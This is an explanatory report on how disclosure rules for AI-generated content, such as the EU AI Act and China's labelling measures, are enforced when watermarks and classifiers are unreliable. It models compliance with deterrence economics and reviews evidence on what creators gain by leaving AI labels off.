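# Enforcing disclosure of AI-generated content when detection is unreliable

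## What disclosure rules require and how AI content is identified

Disclosure rules for AI-generated content are laws and platform policies that require someone to disclose that AI made or altered an image, video, recording or text. Most are new. China's national rules took effect in September 2025, and the main provisions in the European Union and California followed in August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the EU's rules are meant to reduce impersonation, deception and fraud, and to let people judge for themselves how far to trust what they see.

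The two forms of disclosure are visible labels, which viewers can see or hear, and machine-readable marks, which are meant for software and which most viewers never notice. When both are missing, enforcers must use other evidence to judge whether AI made the content. The available detection tools miss a good deal of AI content and sometimes flag human work.

### From generator to viewer

Suppose a marketing employee at a hotel in Portugal uses a commercial video generator to make an advertisement. The result is a ten-second clip of smiling guests around a pool that is larger than the hotel's real one. The hotel posts the clip on a social media platform, where a woman in Lyon sees it while choosing a holiday.

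The company that offers the generator, known in EU law as the provider, acts first. Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, requires the provider both to put a machine-readable mark in the clip and to give the public a way to detect it. Google, for example, marks its output with a watermark called SynthID and is adopting a metadata standard called C2PA (Massin, 2026, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*).

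The hotel acts next as the deployer, a person or organisation that uses an AI system in the course of professional activity. The employee who typed the request is not a separate deployer. Because the clip makes the pool look better than it is, the Commission would probably count it as a deepfake, which the hotel has to label visibly. The provider's mark isn't enough because the woman in Lyon can't see it. If the hotel had commissioned an advertisement from an agency and left the choice of tools to it, the agency would have to attach the label.

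The laws differ most in what they require of platforms. The AI Act encourages but does not require platforms that only distribute other people's content to preserve marks and labels, because they are neither providers nor deployers. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce systemic risks, and it lists prominent marking of deceptive synthetic media as a possible measure. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, interpret this as a clear expectation for the largest platforms but not a direct legal obligation.

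China's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) require platforms to check the metadata of the files they carry. If a platform finds the AI provider's mark, it must tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If there is no mark but the uploader has declared AI use, it must tell them that the content might be AI-generated. If there is neither a mark nor a declaration, but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of generation, it must label the content as suspected AI-generated.

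Providers mark AI-generated content, deployers or users label it, and platforms detect it and display the disclosure. What a viewer sees may depend on all three. According to *AI disclosure label* (Rijo, 2026), advertisers on Google declare AI content through a setting that Google introduced in July 2026, while Google automatically flags content made with its own generative advertising tools.

The provider's duty is easier to enforce than the hotel's. An authority can test a provider by generating a few clips and checking them for the mark, because it already knows that AI made them. To catch the hotel, it has to find one unlabelled clip among millions and then show that AI made it.

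### Four kinds of evidence

Provenance metadata is information attached to a file about its origin. The main standard, Content Credentials from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), adds a cryptographic signature so that software can check who signed the record and whether anyone has changed it since. A valid signed record is strong evidence, but a missing one proves very little because a screenshot of a picture doesn't copy its record. Even an accurate record doesn't settle what a label should say. In May 2024 Meta introduced a "Made with AI" label that ended up on real photographs that people had retouched with tools such as Adobe's Generative Fill. Photographers complained, as Rijo recounts, and Meta changed the wording to "AI info".

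A watermark is a signal embedded in the content itself, for instance as slight changes to the pixels or sound. It can survive a screenshot, though heavier editing may destroy it. A detector for one company's watermark will not find another's, so a negative result means only that this particular watermark is absent. IPTC (2026), the news industry's standards body for photo metadata, points out that fact-checkers still have to upload an image to each provider's system separately.

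A classifier is a model trained on examples of human and AI-made content to estimate, from the content alone, which of the two it has been given. It is the only one of the four methods that can work when the generator's provider never marked the output and kept no records, but its estimate can be wrong. It typically produces a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which content counts as AI-generated. Lowering the threshold catches more AI content but also flags more human work.

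Providers can also keep records of what their systems produce. With logging, the provider stores information about the outputs and searches it when someone asks about a file. With fingerprinting, it computes a compact summary of each output and compares that with a summary of the questioned file. The law firm PLMJ describes both as complementary measures in the EU's scheme and fingerprinting as better suited to sound and pictures. Because these records are stored separately from the file, nobody can remove them by editing it, but they are useful only if the provider keeps them and answers queries. Privacy law limits them further. In the European Commission's view, marking and detection should not involve processing information about the content's creator, so a match would show that a given system made the hotel's clip, but not who asked for it.

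In China, a provider may supply output without a visible label if the user asks for it and the service agreement makes clear that the user is responsible for labelling it. The provider must then keep the relevant logs for at least six months.

Two numbers describe how well any of these checks works. Sensitivity, written *t*, is the share of undisclosed AI content that the check flags as AI-generated. The false-positive rate, written *f*, is the share of human-made content that it flags. Say a platform checks 1,000 unlabelled clips, of which 200 are AI-generated and 800 are human-made, and flags 160 of the AI clips and 40 of the human-made ones. Then *t* is 160/200, or 0.8, and *f* is 40/800, or 0.05. Although *f* is only 5%, a fifth of the 200 flags are wrong, because the platform checked four times as many human-made clips as AI clips.

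For marks, sensitivity depends on the detector and on how much AI content still carries a mark it can read. A detector that recognises every intact SynthID watermark will still have a low *t* for undisclosed AI video if most of that video came from generators that don't use SynthID or has since lost its watermark.

The AI Act sets no figure for either rate. It requires marking and detection to be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable, as far as technically feasible. The European Commission interprets reliability as accuracy under normal conditions and robustness as accuracy after common alterations and deliberate attacks. Interoperability means that detection works across different providers' systems. Providers need not use techniques that are still undeveloped or unavailable on the market, and a technique's cost is also a factor. IPTC concludes that no existing solution meets all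 four requirements.

### The main laws

The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Law | Who must act | Content | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Providers | Synthetic images, video, audio and text | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | Deployers | Deepfakes, and text that informs the public on matters of public interest | 2 August 2026 |
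| China, labelling Measures | Providers, platforms, app stores and users | Text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes | 1 September 2025 |
| California AI Transparency Act | Providers with over 1 million monthly users; later also large platforms, sites that host models, and makers of cameras and recorders | Images, video and audio | 2 August 2026 for providers; 1 January 2027 for platforms and hosting sites; 1 January 2028 for device makers |
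| India, amended IT Rules | Platforms and services that offer generation tools; the largest social platforms must also obtain and check users' declarations | Realistic synthetic audio, images and video | 20 February 2026 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Businesses that offer generative AI products or services | Generative AI output, with a clearer notice for realistic audio, images and video | 22 January 2026 |
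| New York, synthetic performer law | Whoever produces an advertisement and knows that it contains a synthetic performer | Advertisements | 9 June 2026 |

The December date in the first row comes from the AI Omnibus, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). Until 2 December, a generator already on the market in July had no duty under Article 50(2) to mark its output, so a missing mark from the autumn of 2026 is often not a violation.

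California's law is broadly similar to the EU's but differs considerably in detail. The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), as amended in 2025, requires a provider to embed a hidden disclosure of its name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier, where feasible and reasonable. The provider must also run a free public detection tool. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI disclosure rules become operative* (2026) confirms that these duties began on 2 August. But the provider only has to offer a visible label. The Act does not require the person who posts the video to use it, so the hotel could decline the label without breaking this law.

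The platform duty that starts in January 2027 is also limited. Platforms with more than 2 million monthly users will have to look for provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard, show users what it contains and avoid knowingly stripping it. They will not have to run a classifier, whereas China's category of suspected content implies some search for traces of generation.

Of the remaining laws, India's changed most between draft and adoption. Rijo notes that the government's October 2025 draft would have required labels to cover at least 10% of a picture's surface. The final rules require a prominent label but don't specify a percentage. South Korea's government has said it won't impose fines for at least the first year. New York's rule is the narrowest in the table, but it would apply to the hotel's clip if the hotel advertised there, because the smiling guests aren't real people.

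The AI Act specifies what providers' marks must achieve but lets providers choose the method. The EU's Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 June 2026, describes how to do it. Signing the Code is voluntary. Providers who sign commit to marking content with both digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark, and can add fingerprinting or logging. They also agree to leave existing marks in place when their systems transform someone else's content, to forbid users from removing marks, and to offer free detection. By 2 February 2027 they must make their detectors interoperable, for instance by including public information in the content about which detector to use. The Code does not name a metadata standard, but IPTC thinks only C2PA fits the description. A second section covers deployers and includes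 an optional EU icon for labelling.

Signatories benefit mostly from easier inspections. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, found the Code adequate on 8 and 9 July, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2026). Authorities will therefore focus on whether signatories follow it. Companies that have not signed can expect more requests for information and must show that their own measures are good enough, for example by comparing them with the Code's. Following the Code can also reduce a fine, which for large companies is capped at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, but it does not conclusively prove compliance.

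The European Commission (2026) lists 266 organisations that had signed the Code by 18 November. The provider section has 103 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The deployer section has 219, which must be a tiny fraction of the organisations that publish AI content in Europe. The Code gives authorities a practical way to oversee the big AI providers but hardly helps them oversee deployers such as hotels.

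### What the EU rules leave out

Some unlabelled AI content breaks no rule, however good detection becomes. The largest gap in the EU's scheme is probably the exemption for personal use. If a guest had made the pool video for fun and posted it from a private account, the guest would not have to label it, even if it were a convincing deepfake of a real person. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* lists deepfakes that someone makes in a personal capacity and spreads on social media as an example of exempt use. The exemption does not cover activity that regularly brings in money or is part of a trade or freelance business, so an influencer who lives off advertising is a deployer.

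Rijsbosch and colleagues point out that the exemption could cover a large share of social media users. It also means that an authority that finds an unlabelled deepfake has to establish whether the person who posted it is exempt. The provider must still mark the file, and other laws, such as those on defamation or intimate images, still apply. China's Measures have no comparable exemption for uploaders. Anyone who publishes AI-generated content through a platform has to declare it.

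A second limit is the AI Act's definition of "deepfake", which covers only AI-generated images, recordings or videos that resemble existing people, objects, places, entities or events and that a person would wrongly take for authentic or truthful. The European Commission interprets "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist, so a photorealistic portrait of an invented person can qualify, but an image of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower does not.

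Whether content counts as a deepfake also depends on context. Nobody has to prove an intent to deceive, and it may be enough that children or elderly people in the foreseeable audience would be misled. The same image can be a deepfake in one setting but not in another where viewers don't expect it to be real. In advertising, a real car against an AI-generated landscape normally needs no label, but an AI image that makes a product look better than it is does need one. Evidently artistic or satirical deepfakes need only a disclosure that doesn't spoil the work.

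The guidelines' interpretation is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. An authority could prove that AI made the hotel's clip and still fail to show that the pool looks misleadingly large. It might also have to show when the clip was generated, because deepfakes generated before 2 August 2026 need no label, even if someone posts them later.

For text the duty is narrower still. It covers only published text that informs the public on matters of public interest. This category includes text on politics, health and consumer safety, but not novels or most advertising copy. The publisher does not have to label even this text if a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it and either a human has reviewed it or an editor has exercised control over it. To keep the review from becoming a formality, the European Commission says it must address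 substance and include at least a fact-check. A spell-check or a glance before publication is not enough, and any substantive AI rewriting after the editor signs off voids the exception. The publisher should also make public who holds editorial responsibility.

These conditions are sensible, but a reader can't observe most of them. For example, a newspaper has to label an AI-generated article only if it didn't check the article properly. Proof that AI wrote the article therefore doesn't establish that a label was required, and the evidence that would settle this is in the publisher's own files.

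## How detection, penalties and gains determine compliance

Where a labelling duty applies, the hotel with the flattering pool video still has to decide whether to obey it. Economists usually analyse such decisions using the approach in Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968). Becker assumed that people break a rule when they expect to be better off than if they used their time and resources in another way. On this view, rule-breakers differ from people who obey in what they stand to gain and lose, not necessarily in their motives.

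### The compliance condition

In Becker's model, someone who breaks a rule receives an income *Y* and, with probability *p*, a punishment equivalent to losing an amount of money *S*. Their expected utility is *p* × *U*(*Y* − *S*) + (1 − *p*) × *U*(*Y*), where *U* converts money into satisfaction. For a risk-neutral person, who cares only about the average result, this reduces to *Y* − *pS*.

If a visible label would reduce the hotel's bookings, the hotel gains some amount *G* by leaving it off. With probability *p*, the omission is detected and the hotel faces a sanction *S*. This sanction covers everything the hotel would lose on detection, including a fine, lost reach and damage to its reputation. On average, hiding is worth *G* − *pS* more than labelling, so a risk-neutral hotel labels when *pS* is at least *G*.

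The platform catches the hotel only if it checks the clip and the check correctly identifies it as AI-generated. If the platform checks a share *a* of unlabelled clips and the check has sensitivity *t*, then *p* = *a* × *t*, and the compliance condition is

*a* × *t* × *S* ≥ *G*

or, equivalently, *S* ≥ *G*/(*a* × *t*).

Suppose the label would cost the hotel $50, the platform checks one unlabelled clip in ten, and the check catches 60% of the AI clips it examines. The chance of being caught, *p*, is then 0.1 × 0.6, or 0.06, and the smallest sanction that would get the hotel to label its clip is 50/0.06, or about $833. That is nearly 17 times the $50 gain from not labelling, because the hotel would escape detection 94% of the time.

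This calculation lets the hotel keep its $50 even after detection, which is right if the guests have already booked. If the platform catches the clip before anyone sees it, the hotel loses the gain as well. Hiding then brings in *G* only with probability 1 − *p*, and the condition becomes

*S* ≥ *G*(1 − *p*)/*p*

which gives about $783. The difference between the two answers is always exactly *G*. When *p* is low, it therefore hardly matters whether detection removes the gain.

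Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026) model a content platform in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* and reach a condition of the same form. Creators can work by hand, use AI and label it, or use AI and hide it. Viewers value labelled AI work less, by an amount that varies. If the platform's detector exposes hidden AI use, the creator suffers that discount, incurs a penalty and loses some of the viewers' trust. Rearranging these payoffs shows that an AI user will label if the penalty plus the lost trust is at least *G*(1 − *p*)/*p*. The platform can therefore set a lower penalty if exposure itself reduces viewers' trust. But creators can also respond to a high penalty by giving up AI, so hidden AI content may disappear without many labels replacing it.

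Labelling resembles self-reporting, as when a company tells a regulator about its own oil spill. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1991) shows that self-reporting saves enforcement resources, because the authority doesn't have to identify the people who come forward. It also replaces an uncertain sanction with a certain one. *Law, Public Enforcement of* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2008) explains that an authority can encourage self-reporting by setting the fine for those who report themselves just below the expected fine for those who don't. An authority doesn't have that control over what creators lose by labelling their content as AI-generated, which depends on how viewers react. If viewers strongly dislike AI content, the authority has to raise the expected penalty for not labelling it.

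### From one decision to a compliance rate

AI users differ in how much they gain by hiding their AI use, so the same enforcement leads some to disclose but not others. The compliance rate is the share of AI users whose gain, *G*, is no larger than *a* × *t* × *S*.

Suppose 1,000 AI users each post one clip. Hiding the use of AI would gain 700 of them $10 each, 250 of them $100 and 50 of them $5,000. If *p* is 0.06 and the sanction is $833, the expected sanction is $50, and 70% of users label their clips. Doubling the sanction to $1,667 raises the rate to 95%. Further increases have no effect until the sanction reaches $83,333. A higher sanction changes behaviour only where many people's gains are close to the expected sanction.

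The 95% compliance rate also overstates the rule's effect. In this example, the 50 people who still hide account for almost nine-tenths of the total gain from hiding. If large gains come from large audiences, most of what viewers watch could still be unlabelled.

Full compliance isn't necessarily the right target, though. Polinsky and Shavell give the optimal fine as *h*/*p*, where *h* is the harm that a violation causes, because people then break the rule only if they gain more than others lose. If the hotel's missing label did $20 of harm, the optimal fine would be $333, and a hotel with $50 to gain would keep omitting the label and pay the occasional fine. When detection costs money, it is worth tolerating even some violations that do more harm than good. This reasoning counts the violator's gain as a benefit to society, which is hard to accept when the gain comes from misleading the people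 the label is meant for. It is easier to accept when the clip is harmless and its maker only wants to avoid viewers' prejudice against AI.

### Which term matters most

The table changes one term at a time from the hotel example, in which *G* is $50, *a* is 0.1 and *t* is 0.6.

| Change | *p* | Minimum sanction if the hotel keeps the gain | Minimum sanction if detection removes the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
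| None | 0.06 | $833 | $783 |
| Check twice as many clips (*a* = 0.2) | 0.12 | $417 | $367 |
| Check every clip (*a* = 1) | 0.6 | $83 | $33 |
| Perfect sensitivity (*t* = 1) | 0.1 | $500 | $450 |
| Half the sensitivity (*t* = 0.3) | 0.03 | $1,667 | $1,617 |
| Half the gain (*G* = $25) | 0.06 | $417 | $392 |
| Ten times the gain (*G* = $500) | 0.06 | $8,333 | $7,833 |

If the hotel keeps its gain, doubling *a* or *t* reduces the minimum sanction as much as halving *G*. But checking every clip with the existing detector would lower the sanction to $83, whereas a detector that caught every AI clip would lower it only to $500 if the platform still checked a tenth of its clips. A platform that checks so few clips therefore has more to gain from checking more of them than from improving its detector. The gain from hiding AI use probably varies more than either, from almost nothing for a holiday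 photo to thousands of dollars for an advertising campaign.

Once *p* is fairly high, the minimum sanction also depends a good deal on whether detection removes the gain. Raising *p* from 0.6 to 0.9 cuts the minimum sanction by a third, from $83 to $56, if the hotel keeps its $50. If the hotel loses the $50, the same improvement cuts the sanction by five-sixths, from $33 to less than $6.

Posting many clips does not by itself change a hotel's incentive to hide AI use. If a hotel hides it in 20 clips, the platform has a 71% chance of catching at least one, but the hotel also gains from all 20. The incentive changes only if a single detection harms the hotel more than the penalty for one clip would, for instance because the platform closes its account.

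These figures assume that every correct flag leads to a sanction, but an authority may be unable to prove that the clip needed a label. If only half of correct flags lead to a sanction, the minimum doubles from $833 to $1,667.

In theory, larger penalties can make up for unreliable detection. Becker pointed out that if offenders are risk-neutral, an authority can lower the chance of conviction and raise the punishment by the same factor, which saves money on enforcement without weakening deterrence. A platform that checked only one clip in a hundred could threaten the hotel with a penalty of $8,333.

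A platform might not want to impose high penalties for undisclosed AI use. In Wu and colleagues' model, the platform's most profitable penalty falls to zero once AI content is valuable enough, because exposing AI use reduces the engagement that the platform earns money from. More accurate detection lowers its profit for the same reason. Public authorities don't have this conflict of interest, but there are legal and practical limits on how high they can set penalties, and they will penalize some people who never used AI.

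### False positives and defensive labelling

Wrongful punishment normally weakens deterrence. Polinsky and Shavell credit the economist Ivan Png with emphasising this in 1986. If the authority sometimes punishes people who obey the rule, they have less to gain by obeying. A rule-breaker expects to lose *a* × *t* × *S*. With a false-positive rate of *f*, someone who obeys expects to lose *a* × *f* × *S*. Only the difference deters, so the condition becomes

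*a* × (*t* − *f*) × *S* ≥ *G*

If *f* were 0.1 in the hotel example, the minimum sanction would rise from $833 to $1,000.

Png's result fits a ban on AI. In a photography contest that forbids AI images, honest entrants and cheats all submit unlabelled pictures, and the detector may flag any of them. Under a disclosure rule, AI users can comply by labelling their work, and then they can't be accused of hiding their use of AI. False positives therefore don't make labelling less attractive, so *f* drops out of their condition. It still matters for someone choosing between filming a real pool and secretly generating one, because the real footage could be falsely flagged.

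False accusations fall on people who did not use AI. Suppose a videographer films a real pool and posts the clip without a label. The expected loss from a false accusation is *a* × *f* × *S*. The videographer will avoid it by labelling the footage as AI-generated if *H*, the resulting loss of audience or trust, is smaller. This defensive labelling resembles a problem that Craswell and Calfee described in 1986 and Polinsky and Shavell also cover, in which people take excessive precautions to reduce the risk that a court will wrongly find them at fault.

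A penalty that makes AI users label without frightening human makers into labelling must therefore satisfy

*G*/(*a* × *t*) ≤ *S* ≤ *H*/(*a* × *f*)

Such a penalty exists only if *t*/*f* is at least *G*/*H*. This range extends the standard model and does not come from Becker, Png or Wu and colleagues. Wu and colleagues assume that human creators whom the detector wrongly flags can clear themselves on appeal at no cost, which removes the upper limit.

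With *f* at 0.01 and *H* at $50, the platform wrongly accuses the maker of one unlabelled human-made clip in 1,000, so the upper limit on the penalty is 50/0.001, or $50,000. Deterring the hotel takes only $833, so the platform can choose any penalty between those two amounts. But if an advertiser would gain $5,000 by hiding its use of AI, deterring it takes at least $83,333. A penalty that high would lead the videographer to accept the $50 cost of labelling human-made work, so no single penalty works for both.

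Checking more clips doesn't help, because raising *a* lowers both limits by the same proportion. If the platform checked twice as many, the advertiser's minimum would fall to $41,667, but the videographer's maximum would fall to $25,000. At the original checking rate, perfect sensitivity would lower the minimum to $50,000, equal to the maximum. Reducing false positives is more effective. With a stricter threshold, the detector might catch only 30% of AI clips but wrongly flag just 0.1% of human ones. The advertiser's minimum would then double to $166,667, but the videographer's maximum would rise to $500,000. A detector that misses more AI content can therefore be a better basis for punishment, provided that such a large penalty is possible.

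Appeals can also raise the maximum to $500,000 if they clear 90% of wrongly accused human makers, with negligible time and expense for them, and clear nobody who is guilty. An appeal protects a human maker much less if it takes weeks to prove that a video is real.

The derivation also assumes that everyone is risk-neutral and knows *a*, *t*, *f* and *S*. It assumes that the platform checks human and AI clips at the same rate and imposes the same penalty whether the flag is right or wrong. Finally, it assumes that AI users keep their gain after detection and that nobody punishes human makers for labelling their work as AI-generated. Risk neutrality is probably the least realistic assumption for an individual. Many videographers would pay more than $50 to avoid a one-in-1,000 chance of losing $50,000, so the real maximum is likely to be lower.

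The problem also shrinks when *G* and *H* are similar. A label might cost an advertiser with real footage about as much as it costs a rival with AI footage, in which case some penalty would work with any check that flags AI clips more often than human ones. A fixed penalty causes trouble when it applies to both a large advertiser and a hobbyist. Penalties that rise with the money at stake would avoid much of that trouble.

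At a sanction of $83,333, the expected loss from a false accusation is about $83 per clip, so people who make clips without AI have a reason to use the AI label if it costs them less than that. Those with the least to lose from the label will adopt it first. Some human makers might stop posting instead, since mistaken punishment can also discourage worthwhile activity, as Polinsky and Shavell note. Viewers learn less from the label as more human-made work carries it, even if every AI user complies.

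### Certainty and severity

In the basic condition, a 10% rise in the chance of detection has the same effect as a 10% rise in the penalty. Research on crime doesn't support this. In *Deterrence*, Nagin reviews the evidence and concludes that the certainty of being caught deters crime more effectively than the severity of the punishment. In *Criminal Deterrence*, Chalfin and McCrary (2017) found considerable evidence that crime responds to policing and to good job opportunities, but far less evidence that it responds to harsher sanctions. They describe the evidence for deterrence as mixed overall.

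Nagin relies on five studies of imprisonment:

- In Florida, offending barely changed when young people turned 18 and came under the harsher adult courts.
- In a national survey, young men thought on average that their chance of jail for car theft rose by 5.2 percentage points at the age of criminal majority, but there was no convincing sign that they offended less.
- Longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent deterrent effect.
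- Under California's "three strikes" law, people with two strikes, who faced a very long sentence for a third, had arrest rates about 20% lower than similar people with one. The cost of the extra imprisonment probably far exceeded the benefit.
- In a randomised trial, the imminent threat of a short spell in jail proved a powerful incentive to pay overdue court fines.

The trial is probably the closest to a disclosure rule, since it involved a simple duty that people could fulfil at once. Its sanction was modest but nearly certain for those who didn't pay. Nagin thinks severity has diminishing returns, so introducing a small sanction matters but adding to an already heavy one achieves little. If so, the model is most misleading when gains are large and detection rates are low. Under the formula, raising the threatened penalty from $8,333 to $83,333 should deter many more people, but in practice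 it may deter few more.

Becker offered an explanation that doesn't require changing the model. If people enjoy risk, raising the chance of punishment deters them more than raising its severity by the same proportion. The reverse is true for risk-averse people. It would therefore take a sanction above $833 to deter a hotel that enjoys risk, and a smaller one to deter a risk-averse hotel.

Nagin's explanation is more convincing for disclosure. People who are arrested can lose social and economic standing and the respect of friends and family, whatever sentence follows. People caught hiding their use of AI can suffer similar losses. Suppose $500 of the hotel's $833 sanction is lost reputation and $333 is a fine. Doubling the fine raises the expected loss by only 40%, whereas doubling the chance of detection doubles it. The original condition still holds, but the authority controls only part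 of *S*.

Compliance also depends on how likely people think they are to be caught. According to the US National Institute of Justice, even draconian punishment is an ineffective deterrent if offenders think they have only a slim chance of being caught. This is a problem for a rule with a 6% detection rate. But people tend to overestimate the likelihood of rare events. Mapping Ignorance's *Crime deterrence* (2017) describes an argument by Durlauf and Nagin that, for this reason, a small increase in a very low perceived risk can have a large effect. A platform might therefore improve compliance more by publicising a few extra detections than by announcing a bigger penalty.

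Tyler (2024) ranks the likelihood of punishment as most important, followed by its speed and then its severity. In the compliance condition, speed matters only because early detection can remove the gain, which lowers the minimum sanction by just $50 at a 6% detection rate. If Tyler's ranking also applies to disclosure, the model understates the value of catching clips early.

It is uncertain how far these findings apply to AI disclosure. Much of the research concerns street crime and prison, and an AI company with a legal department is probably closer to Becker's calculating offender than an 18-year-old in Florida is. Large fines may therefore work better on providers and big advertisers than on people who post the occasional clip. Chalfin and McCrary also found that better lawful work makes crime less attractive. Similarly, a label with fewer drawbacks for its user makes hiding AI use less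 attractive, even without detection.

### Labelling without enforcement

Many people obey rules without weighing the penalty at all. Polinsky and Shavell describe social norms as a partial substitute for law enforcement. People who break a moral rule tend to feel guilty, and others may disapprove of them. If hiding AI use would make the hotel's owner feel bad enough to give up *N* dollars to avoid it, the condition becomes

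*a* × *t* × *S* + *N* ≥ *G*

When *N* is $20, the minimum sanction falls from $833 to $500. When *N* is $50 or more, the hotel labels its clip even if nobody checks.

Only guilt works this way, however. Other people can't disapprove of AI use they never discover, so poor detection weakens their influence just as it weakens a fine. Polinsky and Shavell also caution that private gains are often large enough to outweigh moral incentives. Norms may restrain the 700 people in the earlier example who would gain $10, but probably not all of those who would gain $5,000.

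Defaults can also produce compliance. Once a provider has built a watermark into its generator, every output carries one without anyone having to decide again. If editing software adds a visible label by default, people who want to hide their AI use have to remove it, and some won't bother. But people who have never heard of the rule leave the label off without intending to hide anything, and a higher penalty won't change that until they hear about it.

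For these reasons, the labelling rate alone, whether high or low, doesn't prove that people are responding to the risk of a penalty. Changes in enforcement and comparisons between people provide better evidence. If deterrence is responsible, labelling should increase after a platform checks more content or punishes more of the violations it finds, and people with more to gain should label less often. If norms or habits are responsible, extra checks should make little difference. Even effective checks may take time to increase labelling because, as Polinsky and Shavell point out, people may not notice at first that the risk has risen.

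## What creators gain by leaving the label off

The hotel's $50 gain from leaving its clip unlabelled was invented. Most researchers who have tried to measure such gains have measured likes, trust or belief, and only a few have measured money.

The gain also depends on why someone leaves the label off. A video creator may fear losing viewers, a designer may fear that clients will think less of their work, and a fraudster needs people to believe that a fake is real.

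### Avoiding an audience discount

The largest study of real posts, by Carney, Riveros and Tully (2026) in the *Journal of Consumer Research*, combined TikTok data from after the platform introduced its disclosure policy with eight preregistered experiments. The data covered 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts, and posts with an AI disclosure received 7 to 8% fewer likes and 7% less combined engagement, according to Science Says' summary, *“Made with AI” gets lower engagement*. Creators choose which posts to label, so the TikTok comparison alone could reflect differences between the posts, but the experiments make that explanation less likely.

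Alongside the drop, people felt 14.5% less connected to creators who used AI and thought those creators had put in 15.6% less effort. Neither concerns about quality nor a general dislike of AI explained the drop. It disappeared when the disclosure named a tool that sounds demanding, such as Photoshop's Neural Filters. A label may therefore hurt a popular influencer more than a hotel to which people feel no personal connection.

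Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer (2026) also found lower engagement with posts labelled as AI-generated or AI-enhanced. Sørensen, writing for Copenhagen Business School, reports that the effect was strongest for emotional content.

Other experiments found little or no effect on engagement. In 2025, Gamage and colleagues tested ten label designs with 911 participants. The labels helped people recognise AI content but didn't significantly change how likely they were to like, comment or share, according to Sherlock Communications' *How Are Audiences Reacting To AI Content Labels?*. Wittenberg and colleagues found that labels saying only that AI made a post had little effect on engagement intentions, according to the research review in *Unspectacular Feed* (2026). These results don't necessarily contradict the TikTok data, because a 7% drop is hard to detect in a survey of 911 people, and people don't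 always do what they say they would.

By contrast, Kuipers (2025), in the Delft master's thesis *Labeling AI-generated Content on Short-Form Video Platforms*, compared 12,315 TikTok and YouTube videos and found that labelled TikTok videos had higher median views than unlabelled ones. The other differences in engagement were negligible. But Kuipers collected the videos through AI-related hashtags, so the creators of many unlabelled videos had already disclosed their use of AI in another way. More successful creators may also be more careful about labelling. The thesis provides little evidence about what creators gain by hiding AI use completely.

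Labels also affect how good people think a work is. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 565 people rated identical paintings lower on liking, beauty, novelty and meaning when they were presented as AI-generated. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reports that when works are unlabeled, people tend to credit the ones they like to humans, whoever made them. Creators whose AI work is good may therefore gain the most from leaving the label off.

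The best evidence on how disclosure affects funding comes from Kickstarter, a crowdfunding site that began requiring creators to disclose AI use in August 2023. In *How to Disclose?*, Wang and Liang (2026) studied 35,832 projects from the year before and the year after the rule. Compared with other projects, AI-related ones raised 39.8% less money after the rule and attracted 23.9% fewer backers. The typical project in the sample (the geometric mean) raised about $1,700, so a 39.8% loss would be about $680. Projects lost more when AI had done more of the work or the disclosure sounded too enthusiastic, and less when the disclosure was specific and personal.

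Disclosure alone may not explain the 39.8%. Wang and Liang identified AI-related projects by looking for terms such as "machine learning" in titles and descriptions, so backers could often have known about the AI before the rule. Only 1,220 of the 20,514 later projects explicitly disclosed AI use, probably fewer than half of the AI-related ones. The two groups followed similar trends before August 2023, but backers may have become more hostile to AI over the following year for other reasons.

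A label can also change sales when the content only describes the product. Choi, Ghose and colleagues ran a randomised experiment with 152,634 users of an Asian car-sales platform (*When AI Disclosure Backfires*). Some users saw a summary of customer reviews that listed a car's strengths and weaknesses. Labelling this summary as AI-generated increased the rate of dealer appointments by 18%, but the group that saw the label bought 38 cars, compared with 70 in a similar-sized group that didn't. The researchers think buyers trusted the AI to have read all the reviews and so took the weaknesses more seriously. When the summary listed only strengths, the label made almost no difference to purchases (87 with it and 85 without). The purchase counts are small, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

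On a platform that limits earnings from AI-generated content, a label could reduce a creator's income even if the audience doesn't mind AI. Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined the rules of 40 platforms in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, and Rijsbosch and colleagues list limits on earnings among the measures they found.

### Avoiding professional suspicion

People who sell their skill or judgement mainly risk losing trust when they disclose AI use. Schilke and Reimann (2025) ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, and disclosure reduced trust in every one. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) gives three of the results: students had 16% less trust in a professor who used AI for grading, investors had 18% less trust in firms whose advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients had 20% less trust in graphic designers who disclosed using AI. Trust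 also fell among participants who often used AI themselves.

Schilke and Reimann's follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), used written interviews and an experiment to find out why disclosing AI use affects trust. People saw work done with AI as less normal, the person as less committed to the job, and the result as less authentic. A researcher who had AI help with a paper might keep quiet about it for the same reasons.

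Trust falls even further when somebody else exposes the AI use than when the creator discloses it. That extra loss deters creators from staying silent only if exposure is likely. If a designer would lose 20% of clients' trust by disclosing and 30% by being exposed, and faces no other penalty, staying silent is better on average unless the chance of exposure is above two-thirds.

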